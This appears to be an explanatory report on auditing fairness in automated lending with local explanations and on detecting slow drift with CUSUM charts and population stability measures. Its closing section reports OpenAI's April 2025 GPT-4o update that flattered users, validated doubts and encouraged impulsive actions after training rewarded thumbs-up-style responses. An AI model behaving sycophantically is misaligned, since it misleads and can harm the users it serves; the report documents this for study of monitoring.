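Explanations of single decisions might reveal more when combined, as the recommendations in Keita and colleagues' experiment did. An analyst could collect all the explanations, sort them by group and compare the averages. SHAP attributions recover a gap in approval rates exactly if the analyst has group labels and explanations of both approvals and refusals. Methods that only approximate the model recover the gap roughly.

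### Splitting a gap by feature

The SHAP attributions for an applicant x add up to the model's output f(x) minus its average output E[f] over the reference population:

φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_M(x) = f(x) − E[f]

Averaging both sides over everyone in group A gives that group's average output minus E[f]. Doing the same for group B and subtracting removes E[f]:

average f in A − average f in B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B)

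The sum runs over all M features. If f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the left side is the difference in selection rates, and each term on the right is one feature's share of it. The shares add up exactly for any model. But the analyst must use the same reference population for everyone. If each applicant's reference is their own group, the attributions in every group average zero and the gap disappears.

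In town 1, the lender approved 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B. Credit history there has an attribution of +0.49 for every approved applicant and −0.51 for every refused one.

| Explanations collected | Average in group A | Average in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.60 × 0.49 − 0.40 × 0.51 = +0.09 | 0.42 × 0.49 − 0.58 × 0.51 = −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Refusals only | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
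| Approvals only | +0.49 | +0.49 | 0 |

Someone who collected only the refusals, labelled by group, would find the same average attribution in both groups. They could count the refusals in each group, but they could not calculate refusal rates without knowing how many people in each group had applied.

An analyst who has every decision and every group label can find the gap by counting. The attributions also show which features the gap comes from. This is obvious when a model uses a single feature, but most models use many.

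Take the earlier lender that scores income, debt and time at the address, with debt counting double, and suppose that its applicants fall into two equally large groups:

| | Average in group A | Average in group B | Contribution to the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $43,000 | $37,000 | +6 |
| Debt | $9,000 | $7,000 | −4 |
| Time at address | 6 years | 4 years | +2 |
| Score | 51 | 47 | +4 |

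Income and time at the address put group B 8 points behind, but its smaller debts reduce the gap to 4. If the lender stopped counting debt, the gap would double. Comparing average scores would not have revealed this. Algorithm Audit found a similar offset in the Dutch fraud checks, where the age criterion slightly narrowed the disparity.

The table explains a gap in scores, which may differ from the gap in approvals because a shift in scores changes the outcome only for applicants near the cutoff. To explain the approval gap, the analyst has to compute attributions for the approve-or-refuse decision itself.

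When features are correlated, the analyst's choice of v (the expected output when only some features are known) affects how much of the gap is attributed to each feature, but not the total gap.

### Auditing one decision at a time

Averages by feature do not show which applicants a model treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes an audit to find those applicants and also compare groups.

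The auditor divides the model's inputs into protected proxies, such as sex and race, and merit features, such as education. For each applicant, the auditor replaces the protected proxies with the values of the more favoured group, keeps the other inputs the same and runs the model again. The original score minus the new one is the applicant's counterfactual shift. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, the auditor flags the decision. An applicant counts as harmed if the model rejected them originally but would have advanced them after the change. The auditor only has to query the model, twice per applicant, so the method works even when the model's internal workings are secret.

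Barach tested the method on two public datasets. Adult contains US census records, and Barach treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to advancing to the next stage of hiring. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, for whom the favourable outcome was a low-risk rating. Barach trained a simple statistical model on each dataset. The inputs included the protected characteristics of sex, race and being over 40 for Adult, and race for COMPAS.

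The Adult model was extremely unequal, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.078 for women. The average shift was +7.5 points for men and −8.0 for women. Protected characteristics changed 8 percent of the 14,653 test decisions and harmed the applicant in about 130, or 0.9 percent of the total.

The size of an applicant's shift predicted well whether their decision had flipped, with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of the harmed applicants, while choosing the same number by group membership would find 6 percent.

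This is an advantage over group statistics, which do not show which applications to reopen. With Barach's ranking, an employer could find about 70 of the harmed applicants by rereading about 730 files. The rest are much harder to find, and reaching 80 percent of them would require reviewing 34 percent of all decisions.

Barach also ranked decisions by the share of their total attribution that came from protected features, but this ranking had an AUC of 0.265, which is worse than guessing. An applicant far below the cutoff can have a large attribution for sex but would be rejected whatever their sex, while a small attribution can decide the outcome for someone near the cutoff. A reviewer who looked for large attributions to protected features would therefore often choose the wrong cases to review.

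### How much the audit proves

The AUC of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because the audit generates the labels it is tested against, and nobody independently judged whether the flagged decisions were unfair. Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips when the protected proxies change, and calculates both the flip and the shift from the same two scores. The AUC therefore measures how well the size of a shift predicts whether the score crosses the cutoff. Ranking applicants only by how close they were to the cutoff, with no information about bias, achieves an AUC of 0.883.

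Barach also argues that the shifts, averaged by group, reproduce the group disparity. The results support this for Adult but not for COMPAS:

| Comparison | Gap in favourable outcomes | Gap in average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 17.0 percentage points | 15.4 score points |
| Adult, white and non-white people | 8.7 percentage points | 7.9 score points |
| COMPAS, white and African-American defendants | 27.2 percentage points | 1.2 score points |

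Scores and outcome rates are measured in different units, so the two columns need not be equal. But COMPAS has the largest gap in outcomes and by far the smallest gap in shifts, so an auditor who saw only the shifts would have ranked its disparity last. By Barach's derivation, the shifts add up only to the part of the score gap that the declared proxies contribute. In COMPAS, most of the disparity evidently came through other inputs, including age and earlier offences.

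The difference between the men's and women's averages on Adult does not measure the effect of sex alone. The audit compares everyone with a male baseline, so setting sex to its baseline value cannot change a man's score. The men's average of +7.5 must therefore come from race and age.

The audit's result depends on how the auditor classifies the inputs. In town 1, if the auditor counts credit history as merit, the lender has no protected inputs, so every shift is zero and the audit flags nothing. If the auditor counts it as a proxy and sets it to eight years, all 980 refusals flip, including 400 in group A. Neither result is 0.18, and the audit cannot determine which classification is right. Barach acknowledges that the method misses proxies the auditor doesn't declare.

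Barach then reversed every flagged decision. The Adult ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, and the COMPAS ratio rose from 0.645 to 0.703. All three still fail the four-fifths rule. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to merit features, such as education and working hours, that correlate with the protected characteristics. Barach therefore recommends sending flagged decisions to human reviewers instead of correcting them automatically.

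Those reviewers would also receive an explanation of each flagged decision, but the explanation can be incomplete. One harmed applicant scored 28 and would have scored 66 without the influence of the protected proxies. The itemised explanation accounts for only about 22 of the 38 missing points because it comes from a simpler approximation of the model.

### Comparing average attributions between groups

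Papanikou and colleagues tested whether ordinary explanation methods agree with group measures. They trained random forests to predict high incomes from the Adult data and from 2023 census surveys of California and Louisiana. They then generated LIME and SHAP explanations for samples of 50 or 100 people per group and averaged the attributions for sex and race. The table shows the results for people the models predicted to have high incomes. A positive figure means the attribution favoured men over women, or White people over Black people.

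| Dataset and characteristic | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in LIME attributions | Gap in SHAP attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 points | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, sex | 10.8 points | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 points | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| Adult, race | 9.9 points | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| California, race | 13.7 points | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Louisiana, race | 26.1 points | 0.095 | 0.085 |

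For sex, the LIME differences rank the three datasets in the same order as the gaps in predictions, and both LIME and SHAP show the largest difference in Louisiana. Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal outcomes come with similar signs of unequal reasoning. The results for race are weaker. In the Adult data, White people received favourable predictions 9.9 points more often, yet the LIME difference was almost zero and the SHAP difference apparently ran the other way. An analyst who checked only the attributions for race could have judged that model fair or suspected a bias against White people.

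These figures are consistent with the SHAP identity, which applies to all features and all decisions together. Papanikou and colleagues looked at one feature at a time, among people with favourable predictions, so we should not expect their averages to add up to the gap. The small samples may also have added noise.

Counterfactual explanations did reveal the racial difference in the Adult data. Papanikou and colleagues used DiCE, a program that searches for changes that would reverse an unfavourable prediction. The changes included race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people. The average distance to a favourable prediction was also longer for Black people (5.6, compared with 4.1 for White people) and for women (5.1, compared with 3.9 for men).

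These distances require only refusals and group labels, so they can reveal a disparity that average SHAP attributions for refusals miss. But they do so only if one group's refused applicants are further from the cutoff. In town 1, every refused applicant needs two more years of credit history, so the average distance is the same in both groups.

Papanikou and colleagues then retrained the models without sex as an input. The gap between men and women fell from 25.6 to 12.9 points in Louisiana and from 10.8 to 6.4 in California, but only from 16.5 to 15.2 for Adult. In the Adult data, the attributions increased for marital status and household relationship, which both correlate strongly with sex. Removing race from the Adult model slightly widened the racial gap, to 10.2 points.

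The shift towards marital status shows where the influence of sex went, which the gap alone would not show. But a reader needs the earlier model for comparison and some knowledge of which features correlate with sex.

Many summaries of feature importance ignore plus and minus signs so that positive and negative attributions do not cancel out, but this can also hide a disparity. In the Adult data, it made the average LIME attribution for sex almost equal for men and women, although sex mostly helped men and hurt women. In town 1, ignoring the signs would give averages of 0.498 for group A and 0.502 for group B, and the 18-point gap would almost disappear.

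### Comparing similar applicants

Another approach compares the explanations of similar people instead of whole groups. Popoola and Sheppard propose that explanations are fair when their distribution is the same in every group for applicants with the same relevant features:

P(E(X) given X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) given X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel stands for the features relevant to the task, and a and b are two groups. A model that counts debt more heavily against one group, like the one they imagine, would fail this test. The lender in town 1 would pass, because everyone with the same credit history gets the same explanation.

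Whether the lender passes the test depends on which features count as relevant. If credit history didn't count, the test would compare all 1,000 applicants in group A with all 1,000 in group B, and the lender would fail because more members of group B receive the explanation for a refusal. As with Barach's audit, someone must first decide which differences between applicants are legitimate.

### When explanations are less accurate for one group

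The explanations being added up must also match the model about equally well in every group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this with data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They measured how often the simple model inside each explanation made the same prediction as the original model.

LIME's explanations matched the original model in more than 85 percent of cases overall, but the rate was much lower for some groups. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, the lowest match rate for any racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a neural network that predicted incomes, the rates for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The differences were no more than about 2 points for the patients and defendants. They were similarly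 small when the original model was a logistic regression, which is closer to the weighted sums that LIME fits.

SHAP showed no differences when its explanations included every feature, because the attributions then add up to the model's output. Differences appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some features, as people often do to make explanations readable. A refusal letter that lists four principal reasons is also shortened in this way, so an analyst cannot expect thousands of such letters to add up to the gap.

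Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how these errors affect an estimated disparity. Write the prediction of the explanation's simple model as E(x) = f(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is its error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives:

gap according to the explanations − true gap = average ε in A − average ε in B

Suppose LIME's simple models overstate the approval rate by 10 points for both groups in town 1. They imply rates of 70 and 52 percent, and the gap is still 18 points. If they overstate only group B's rate by 10 points, the estimated gap shrinks to 8 points, and an analyst could report it without noticing the error.

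In the experiments with LIME, average errors differed between groups by 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points. A disparity reconstructed from LIME would have been wrong by about that much, which is tolerable when the true gap is 18 points but not when it is 2. For the income model, match rates for men and women differed by 20.6 points but average errors differed by only 0.8, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. LIME's explanations of that model would have given a nearly correct estimate of the disparity while misdescribing many individual predictions.

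Balagopalan and colleagues reduced some of the differences by refitting LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong, but this did not help on every dataset. They recommend reporting how accurate explanations are for each group, because an overall average can hide poor explanations for a minority. This also requires group labels.

### Can outsiders check the explanations?

Explanations can be made misleading, so a regulator or a group of applicants may want to verify them before adding them up. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data verification would take when outsiders see only a random sample of decisions and their explanations.

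In their analysis, a local explanation is a simple rule plus the region where it is supposed to hold. For example, a lender might claim that it refuses everyone who earns between $28,000 and $32,000 and owes more than $10,000. To check this claim, an auditor needs other applicants in the same region. If the sample contains none, the lender could have claimed almost anything and the auditor couldn't disprove it.

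The amount of data required depends on λ, the share of the population that falls into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor may fail if the number of decisions n is no larger than:

c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. With this little data, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate of the explanations' accuracy will be wrong at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the number of decisions the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If a region covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million decisions or more.

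The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which an explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one in a billion.

This result concerns difficult cases, and many lending rules are easier. In town 1, the rule "refuse anyone with less than five years of credit history" covers almost half of applicants, so a small sample would be enough to check it. The analysis does not cover SHAP, because SHAP's attributions do not come with a region in which a simple rule should hold. The limit may also not apply to a regulator who can run the model on any input or inspect it directly, but an association of refused applicants usually can't do either.

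Counting outcomes is much easier. A random sample of 1,000 decisions from each group would usually measure a gap like the one in town 1 to within about 4 percentage points, whether the model used one feature or 500. Outsiders who have group labels and a representative sample of decisions can therefore establish that a disparity exists long before they can verify the explanations for it.

### Explanation tools in consumer lending

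The most detailed test in lending comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies and several free ones on the same set of underwriting models. They built the models using real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest model used a few features and the most complex used hundreds.

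Nobody knows the true causes of a complex model's disparities, so the researchers could not check the tools' explanations against them. Instead, they checked whether the features that a tool identified mattered more than randomly chosen features or closely correlated ones. In one test for disparities, they made the distribution of the identified features equal across groups and measured how much the disparity shrank.

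Some tools passed, identifying features that accounted for a significant part of the disparity, even in complex models. This is good evidence that explanation methods can help locate the source of a disparity once the analyst has group labels. Other tools did no better than random selection, so the choice of tool matters a lot.

The more accurate tools also tended to agree with one another, particularly when the researchers took correlations between features into account. For example, a simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex model has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If late payments account for 6 points of a gap, each of the three features might receive only 2 points and rank below an unrelated feature with 3. Adding up the attributions of related features would put late payments back at the top.

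The tools agreed much less when they had to suggest how a refused applicant could get approved. Depending on the model, two tools' suggestions had no feature in common for 62 to 88 percent of refused applicants. The researchers did not check whether the differing features were closely related, so the real disagreement may be smaller. Still, an analyst who added up such suggestions by group could reach different conclusions with different tools.

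The explanations gave their weakest results when used to reduce disparities. Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce disparities by dropping or altering the few features that contribute most. In the evaluation, dropping the features that the companies recommended did not significantly improve fairness and made the models considerably less accurate. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* reports that adjusting a narrow subset of features produced "little to no improvement in fairness".

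Experiments by Papanikou and colleagues suggest that when a lender removes one feature and retrains the model, correlated features can take over its role. An attribution correctly describes a feature's share of the gap in the existing model, but it does not predict the gap in a retrained one. If time at the address contributes 2 points to a gap, dropping it may shrink the gap by much less than 2 points because the new model gives more weight to whether someone rents.

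Automated methods worked better. Some train a model both to be accurate and to keep the gap between groups small. Others train a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's outputs, and penalise the first model when those predictions are accurate. Both approaches can adjust hundreds of features together, and they gave lenders a range of models with smaller disparities and modestly lower accuracy. They reduce the gap by measuring it directly during training and do not need explanations of individual decisions.

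The models in the evaluation had not gone through the testing and revision a commercial lender would do. The company that supplied the credit data also required the researchers to mask some feature names, so the tools' makers could not use their knowledge of lending. Real lenders might therefore get better results from adjusting individual features.

### Which explanations should a regulator demand?

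A regulator that can examine only a short summary of a complex model has to choose what the summary should contain. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) analysed this choice mathematically in *Unpacking the Black Box*. The explanations they studied summarise a whole model rather than single decisions, but someone who condenses thousands of local explanations into a short list of important features faces the same choice.

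In their analysis, a lender wants its predictions f(x) to be as close as possible to actual repayment y, which is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also dislikes a gap in average predictions between the majority and the minority:

lender's goal: −E[(y − f(x))²]

regulator's goal: −E[(y − f(x))²] − λ × (average f in the majority − average f in the minority)

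In these formulas, λ is the weight that the regulator places on the gap. The regulator cannot process a model with hundreds of variables. It sees only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables, and it can require the regression's coefficients to have certain values. The lender can choose everything else about the model.

A standard explanation would include the variables that best summarise the model's predictions. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess proved that the regulator does better with variables chosen to reflect its disagreement with the lender. When the disagreement is about a gap between groups, the best variables are those that most accurately predict group membership. These may matter little to the model's predictions overall, so a list of the most important features may leave them out.

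If the regulator can use group labels, the best explanation for controlling a group disparity is even simpler, because it is just the model's average prediction for each group.

They tested the theory on about 300,000 credit records of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012, and estimated minority status from names and addresses. The full model used 518 variables, and each explanation used five. A lender that approved everyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repayment would have produced these results:

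| Regulator's approach | Gap in approval rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Complex model, with a constraint on the five variables that best predict repayment | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex model, with a constraint on the five variables that best predict minority status | 0.04 points | 0.103 |
| Simple model with only five variables | 1.8 points | 0.110 |

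Both constraints greatly reduced the gap, and the one aimed at minority status almost eliminated it with hardly any further loss of accuracy. The simple model was fully transparent, but it was less accurate than either constrained model and left a larger gap. A rule allowing only simple, readable models would have been worse for both the regulator and the minority applicants.

The result depends on the cutoff. Under the best constraint, the average predicted chance of repayment was still 4 percentage points higher for the majority, down from 10 points without a constraint. Lenders that approved applicants at a different cutoff, or used the predictions to set interest rates, could still treat the groups unequally. The analysis also assumes that the regulator knows the data distribution and can enforce the coefficients it chooses, which gives it much more power than reading explanations after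 the fact would.

A regulator can check such a summary before the lender uses the model, whereas defaults take months or years to appear. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, treat this timing as a separate choice. A rule can apply before a lender trains a model, between training and use, or once the model is making real decisions, and the regulator can check compliance at a different stage from the one the rule covers. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess suggest combining checks on explanations before a model's release with penalties for bad results afterwards, because results alone don't clearly show whether a lender chose poorly or had bad luck.

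## Why does slow drift escape case-by-case review?

A regulator that checks a model before release learns how it treats applicants at that time, but drift can later make those findings out of date. Someone who reviews one file at a time may notice a sudden change but will probably miss a slow one, because it consists of small differences between decisions made months apart.

### What can change

Let X stand for an applicant's features and Y for the outcome, such as whether the applicant would repay. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, starts from two ways of writing their joint distribution:

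P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y)

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y given X) stays the same. The mix of loan applicants changes, but people with any given features are as likely to repay as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) links such shifts to changes in the causes of the features, as when a factory closure lowers incomes in a town.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. For example, fewer applicants would repay, but the ones who did would have the same range of features as before. In concept drift, P(Y given X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, an income that used to be enough to repay a loan no longer is, perhaps because rents have risen.

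A lender's decisions can also drift when none of these quantities changes, if the lender retrains its model or moves the cutoff.

Drift is not always harmful. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that a model may perform about as well after a shift in its data as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cautions that accuracy depends on how common each outcome is, so label shift alone can trigger an alarm in a monitor that tracks accuracy, even when the model has not changed.

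Accuracy can even improve as lending gets worse. In group A of town 2, the lender approved 480 of the 600 people who would repay and 30 of the 400 who would default, so 85 percent of its decisions were right. Suppose only 400 of the next 1,000 applicants would repay, and the lender approves the same share of each kind of applicant as before. It then approves 320 people who would repay and 45 who would default. Its accuracy rises to 87.5 percent, while the default rate among its borrowers doubles from 6 to 12 percent.

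Incremental drift, in which conditions change slightly at every step, is the hardest kind to see in individual files because no month looks very different from the one before. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes it from abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, and gradual drift, in which old and new conditions coexist for a while. Old conditions can also return, as they might for a lender whose applicants change with the seasons.

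### Why today's explanation omits last year's model

An explanation produced today can describe today's model perfectly but contain no information about last year's. Suppose a year of updates slowly lowers the lender's starting score from 20 to 18, while the cutoff stays at 42. Every applicant now scores two points less, so the lender refuses people who would previously have scored 42 or 43.

The refused applicant from the first example used to score 27 against an average of 49, and now scores 25 against an average of 47. The gap is still −22, and the SHAP attributions for income, debt and time at the address are still −10, −8 and −4. LIME's weights do not change either, and a refusal letter would give the same reasons. The counterfactual does change, from needing an income of $45,000 to needing $47,000, but the applicant would need last year's counterfactual to know that.

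Explanations also stay accurate after the world changes, even if the model stays fixed. If income becomes a poorer predictor of repayment, an explanation that cites low income still correctly explains the score. A reviewer who checks each file against the lender's policy will find that every decision follows it.

Per-decision methods can detect a change in the model if the lender keeps the old version and runs today's applications through both. If an applicant scores 41 on the current model but 43 on last year's, that is direct evidence that the standard has moved. The lender can also run a fixed set of old applications through each new version. Because the inputs are identical, any difference in the results must come from the model. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed decision proves that the model has changed. These comparisons cannot detect changes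 in the applicants or the economy.

### An approval rate that falls half a point a month

Suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications a month from one group. It approves 50 percent at first, but the rate falls by half a percentage point each month, reaching 44 percent after a year.

A monthly rate also varies by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 points. For the difference between two months it is about 2.2 points, more than four times the real decline, so the rate would appear to have risen in about four of every ten comparisons between adjacent months. The lender would need about 80,000 decisions a month from this group for a half-point fall to equal two standard errors. Comparing adjacent quarters would hardly help, since the rate falls by 1.5 points a quarter and the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points.

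Comparing each month with the original 50 percent works better, because the shortfall keeps growing. A common rule flags any single month that is more than three standard errors from the baseline, which here means a fall of more than 4.7 points. If we ignore random variation, this happens in month 10, when the approval rate reaches 45 percent.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up the shortfalls from earlier months. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, a set of university course notes, describes detecting a gradual shift as its primary use. Each month the analyst measures how many standard errors the rate is below the baseline, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

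Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (50 − rateₜ) ÷ 1.58 − 0.5)

Here Sₜ is the running total in month t. The allowance of 0.5 stops small random dips from adding up. The chart signals when the total passes a limit, here 5.

| Month | Approval rate | Standard errors below baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 48.5% | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 1.26 | 1.35 |
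| 5 | 47.5% | 1.58 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 47.0% | 1.90 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 46.5% | 2.21 | 5.54 |

The total passes 5 in month 7, by which time the lender has approved 140 fewer people than it would have at the original rate. By month 10 the shortfall is 275. If another group's approval rate stayed at 50 percent throughout, the gap between the groups would not breach the four-fifths rule until month 21, when the shortfall would be 1,155. A one-off audit by group at the start would have found no gap.

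Real approval rates would scatter around this line, so the signals could come earlier or later. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives average waiting times for a CUSUM chart with the same allowance and limit. They apply to a shift that happens once and then stays the same size, and to charts that watch for both rises and falls. With one observation a month, the waits are:

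| Size of shift | Three-standard-error rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (false alarm) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 0.5 standard errors | 155 months | 38 months |
| 1 standard error | 44 months | 10 months |
| 3 standard errors | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

The CUSUM chart detects small shifts much sooner and raises fewer false alarms, but it is slightly slower to detect a large, sudden change, so analysts often use both methods together. False alarms add up across charts, so a lender running 50 independent CUSUM charts for different groups and products should expect a false alarm about every nine months.

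Drift takes longer to detect in smaller groups. If the lender decided only 100 applications a month from the group, the standard error would be 5 points. The CUSUM chart would signal in month 15, and the three-standard-error rule would take more than two and a half years. Neither method would show whether the applicants, the model or something else had changed.

### Monitoring applicants before outcomes arrive

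A lender also needs to know whether its model still predicts repayment, which takes much longer to find out. If the lender defines default as falling behind within 12 months, it will not know until month 19 how loans made in month 7 turned out.

Banks therefore monitor whether their applicants still resemble the people on whom they built the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes such measures as an early indication that predicted default rates may turn out to be wrong. The best known is the population stability index, or PSI:

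PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

The analyst sorts applicants into bands by score. For each band i, eᵢ is the share of applicants in that band when the lender built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Every term in the population stability index (PSI) is zero or positive, so a gain in one band cannot cancel a loss in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change.

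Suppose the group in the example began with a quarter of its applicants in each of four bands and moved down as follows:

| Score band | Share at the start | Share after a year | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the cutoff | 25% | 29% | 0.0059 |
| Just below the cutoff | 25% | 27% | 0.0015 |
| Just above the cutoff | 25% | 23% | 0.0017 |
| Far above the cutoff | 25% | 21% | 0.0070 |
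| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.016 |

The approval rate has fallen from 50 to 44 percent, yet the PSI is only 0.016. With 1,000 current applicants and a large original sample, a PSI this high would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tries, so the shift is almost certainly real. The rule of thumb doesn't flag the shift because it is based only on the shift's size, not on the number of applicants. If the analyst used just two bands, approved and refused, the PSI would not pass 0.10 until month 32, when the approval rate had fallen to 34 percent.

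A PSI calculated across all applicants would be even less sensitive. If this group made up a tenth of applicants and the rest did not change, each band's overall share would move a tenth as far, and the PSI would be about a hundred times smaller.

Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives the example of a debt collection model, whose scores may stay the same while inflation or higher interest rates make people less able to pay. A lender cannot detect this change, called concept drift, from the applicants' features alone.

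Medicine has similar problems. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes monitoring of clinical models as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". It proposes separate statistical tests, with known error rates, for changes in the data and for losses in performance. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM charts to models that help doctors interpret scans. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, also has a research project on monitoring data drift and model performance.

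### Pooling explanations over time

Local explanations can help an analyst detect drift if they are pooled. Suppose the lender's formula stays the same, but its applicants' average income falls from $40,000 to $39,000 and their average debt rises from $8,000 to $8,500, so the average score falls from 49 to 47. If the analyst calculates SHAP attributions with last year's applicants as the reference population, this year's attributions will average −1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for time at the address. The two-point fall therefore came equally from lower income and higher debt. The analyst couldn't see this in any single explanation, because one applicant's attributions can easily differ from another's by 10 points or more.

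As in comparisons between groups, the reference population has to stay the same, because updating it every month would make all the averages zero.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a way to compare whole distributions of explanations instead of averages. The analyst generates SHAP or LIME explanations for an older set of cases and a newer one, then trains a second model, the detector, to predict which set each explanation came from. If the detector's AUC is close to 0.5, it does no better than chance, and the explanations have not detectably changed. If the AUC is clearly higher, they have changed, and feature attributions for the detector show which features now affect the original model's output differently.

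The method needs no outcomes, so a lender doesn't have to wait a year for repayment data. It also tends to ignore changes in features that hardly affect the model's output, while a monitor of raw inputs might flag them. However, it misses changes that don't appear in the explanations it uses. When the lender's starting score fell from 20 to 18, the SHAP attributions stayed the same, so the detector would find nothing. A chart of approval rates could show the effect. The method would also miss pure concept drift, because the features and the model stay the same while more borrowers default.

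Attributions can change without the model becoming less accurate, so *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tries to identify which feature shifts damage performance. It tests an explanation by moving the features back towards their original values and checking whether performance recovers as much as the explanation implies. *ShapShift* (2026) uses a related approach to explain changes in a model's predictions by subgroup.

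### Early measurements of changing chatbots

Developers often update a chatbot without changing its name, so users may not know they are talking to a different model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 became much more accurate. GPT-4 declined partly because it had become less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

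Someone who received one wrong answer in June could not have detected this change, because the March version also got about one question in six wrong. Chen and colleagues detected it by asking both versions the same large set of questions.

Two snapshots can't show when a change happened or whether it was sudden. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed this by recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks monthly, and some of them daily. Both projects measured task performance with standard tests, which is much easier than measuring a change in a chatbot's manner.

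### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

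Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through large sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy.

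OpenAI chose the positive measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This change was sudden, so it does not show that people can spot slow drift by reading conversations. However, it is evidence against relying on aggregate measures alone. A CUSUM chart of thumbs-up ratings might have shown an improvement, partly because users liked the faulty answers. A population-level measure can detect only the kinds of failure it reflects, and somebody has to think of a failure before building a measure for it.

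The testers' warning was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers have a similar feeling about updates that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell how reliable such impressions are. The testers had also talked to the model at length and knew OpenAI's guidelines for its behavior, so they were not judging single answers.

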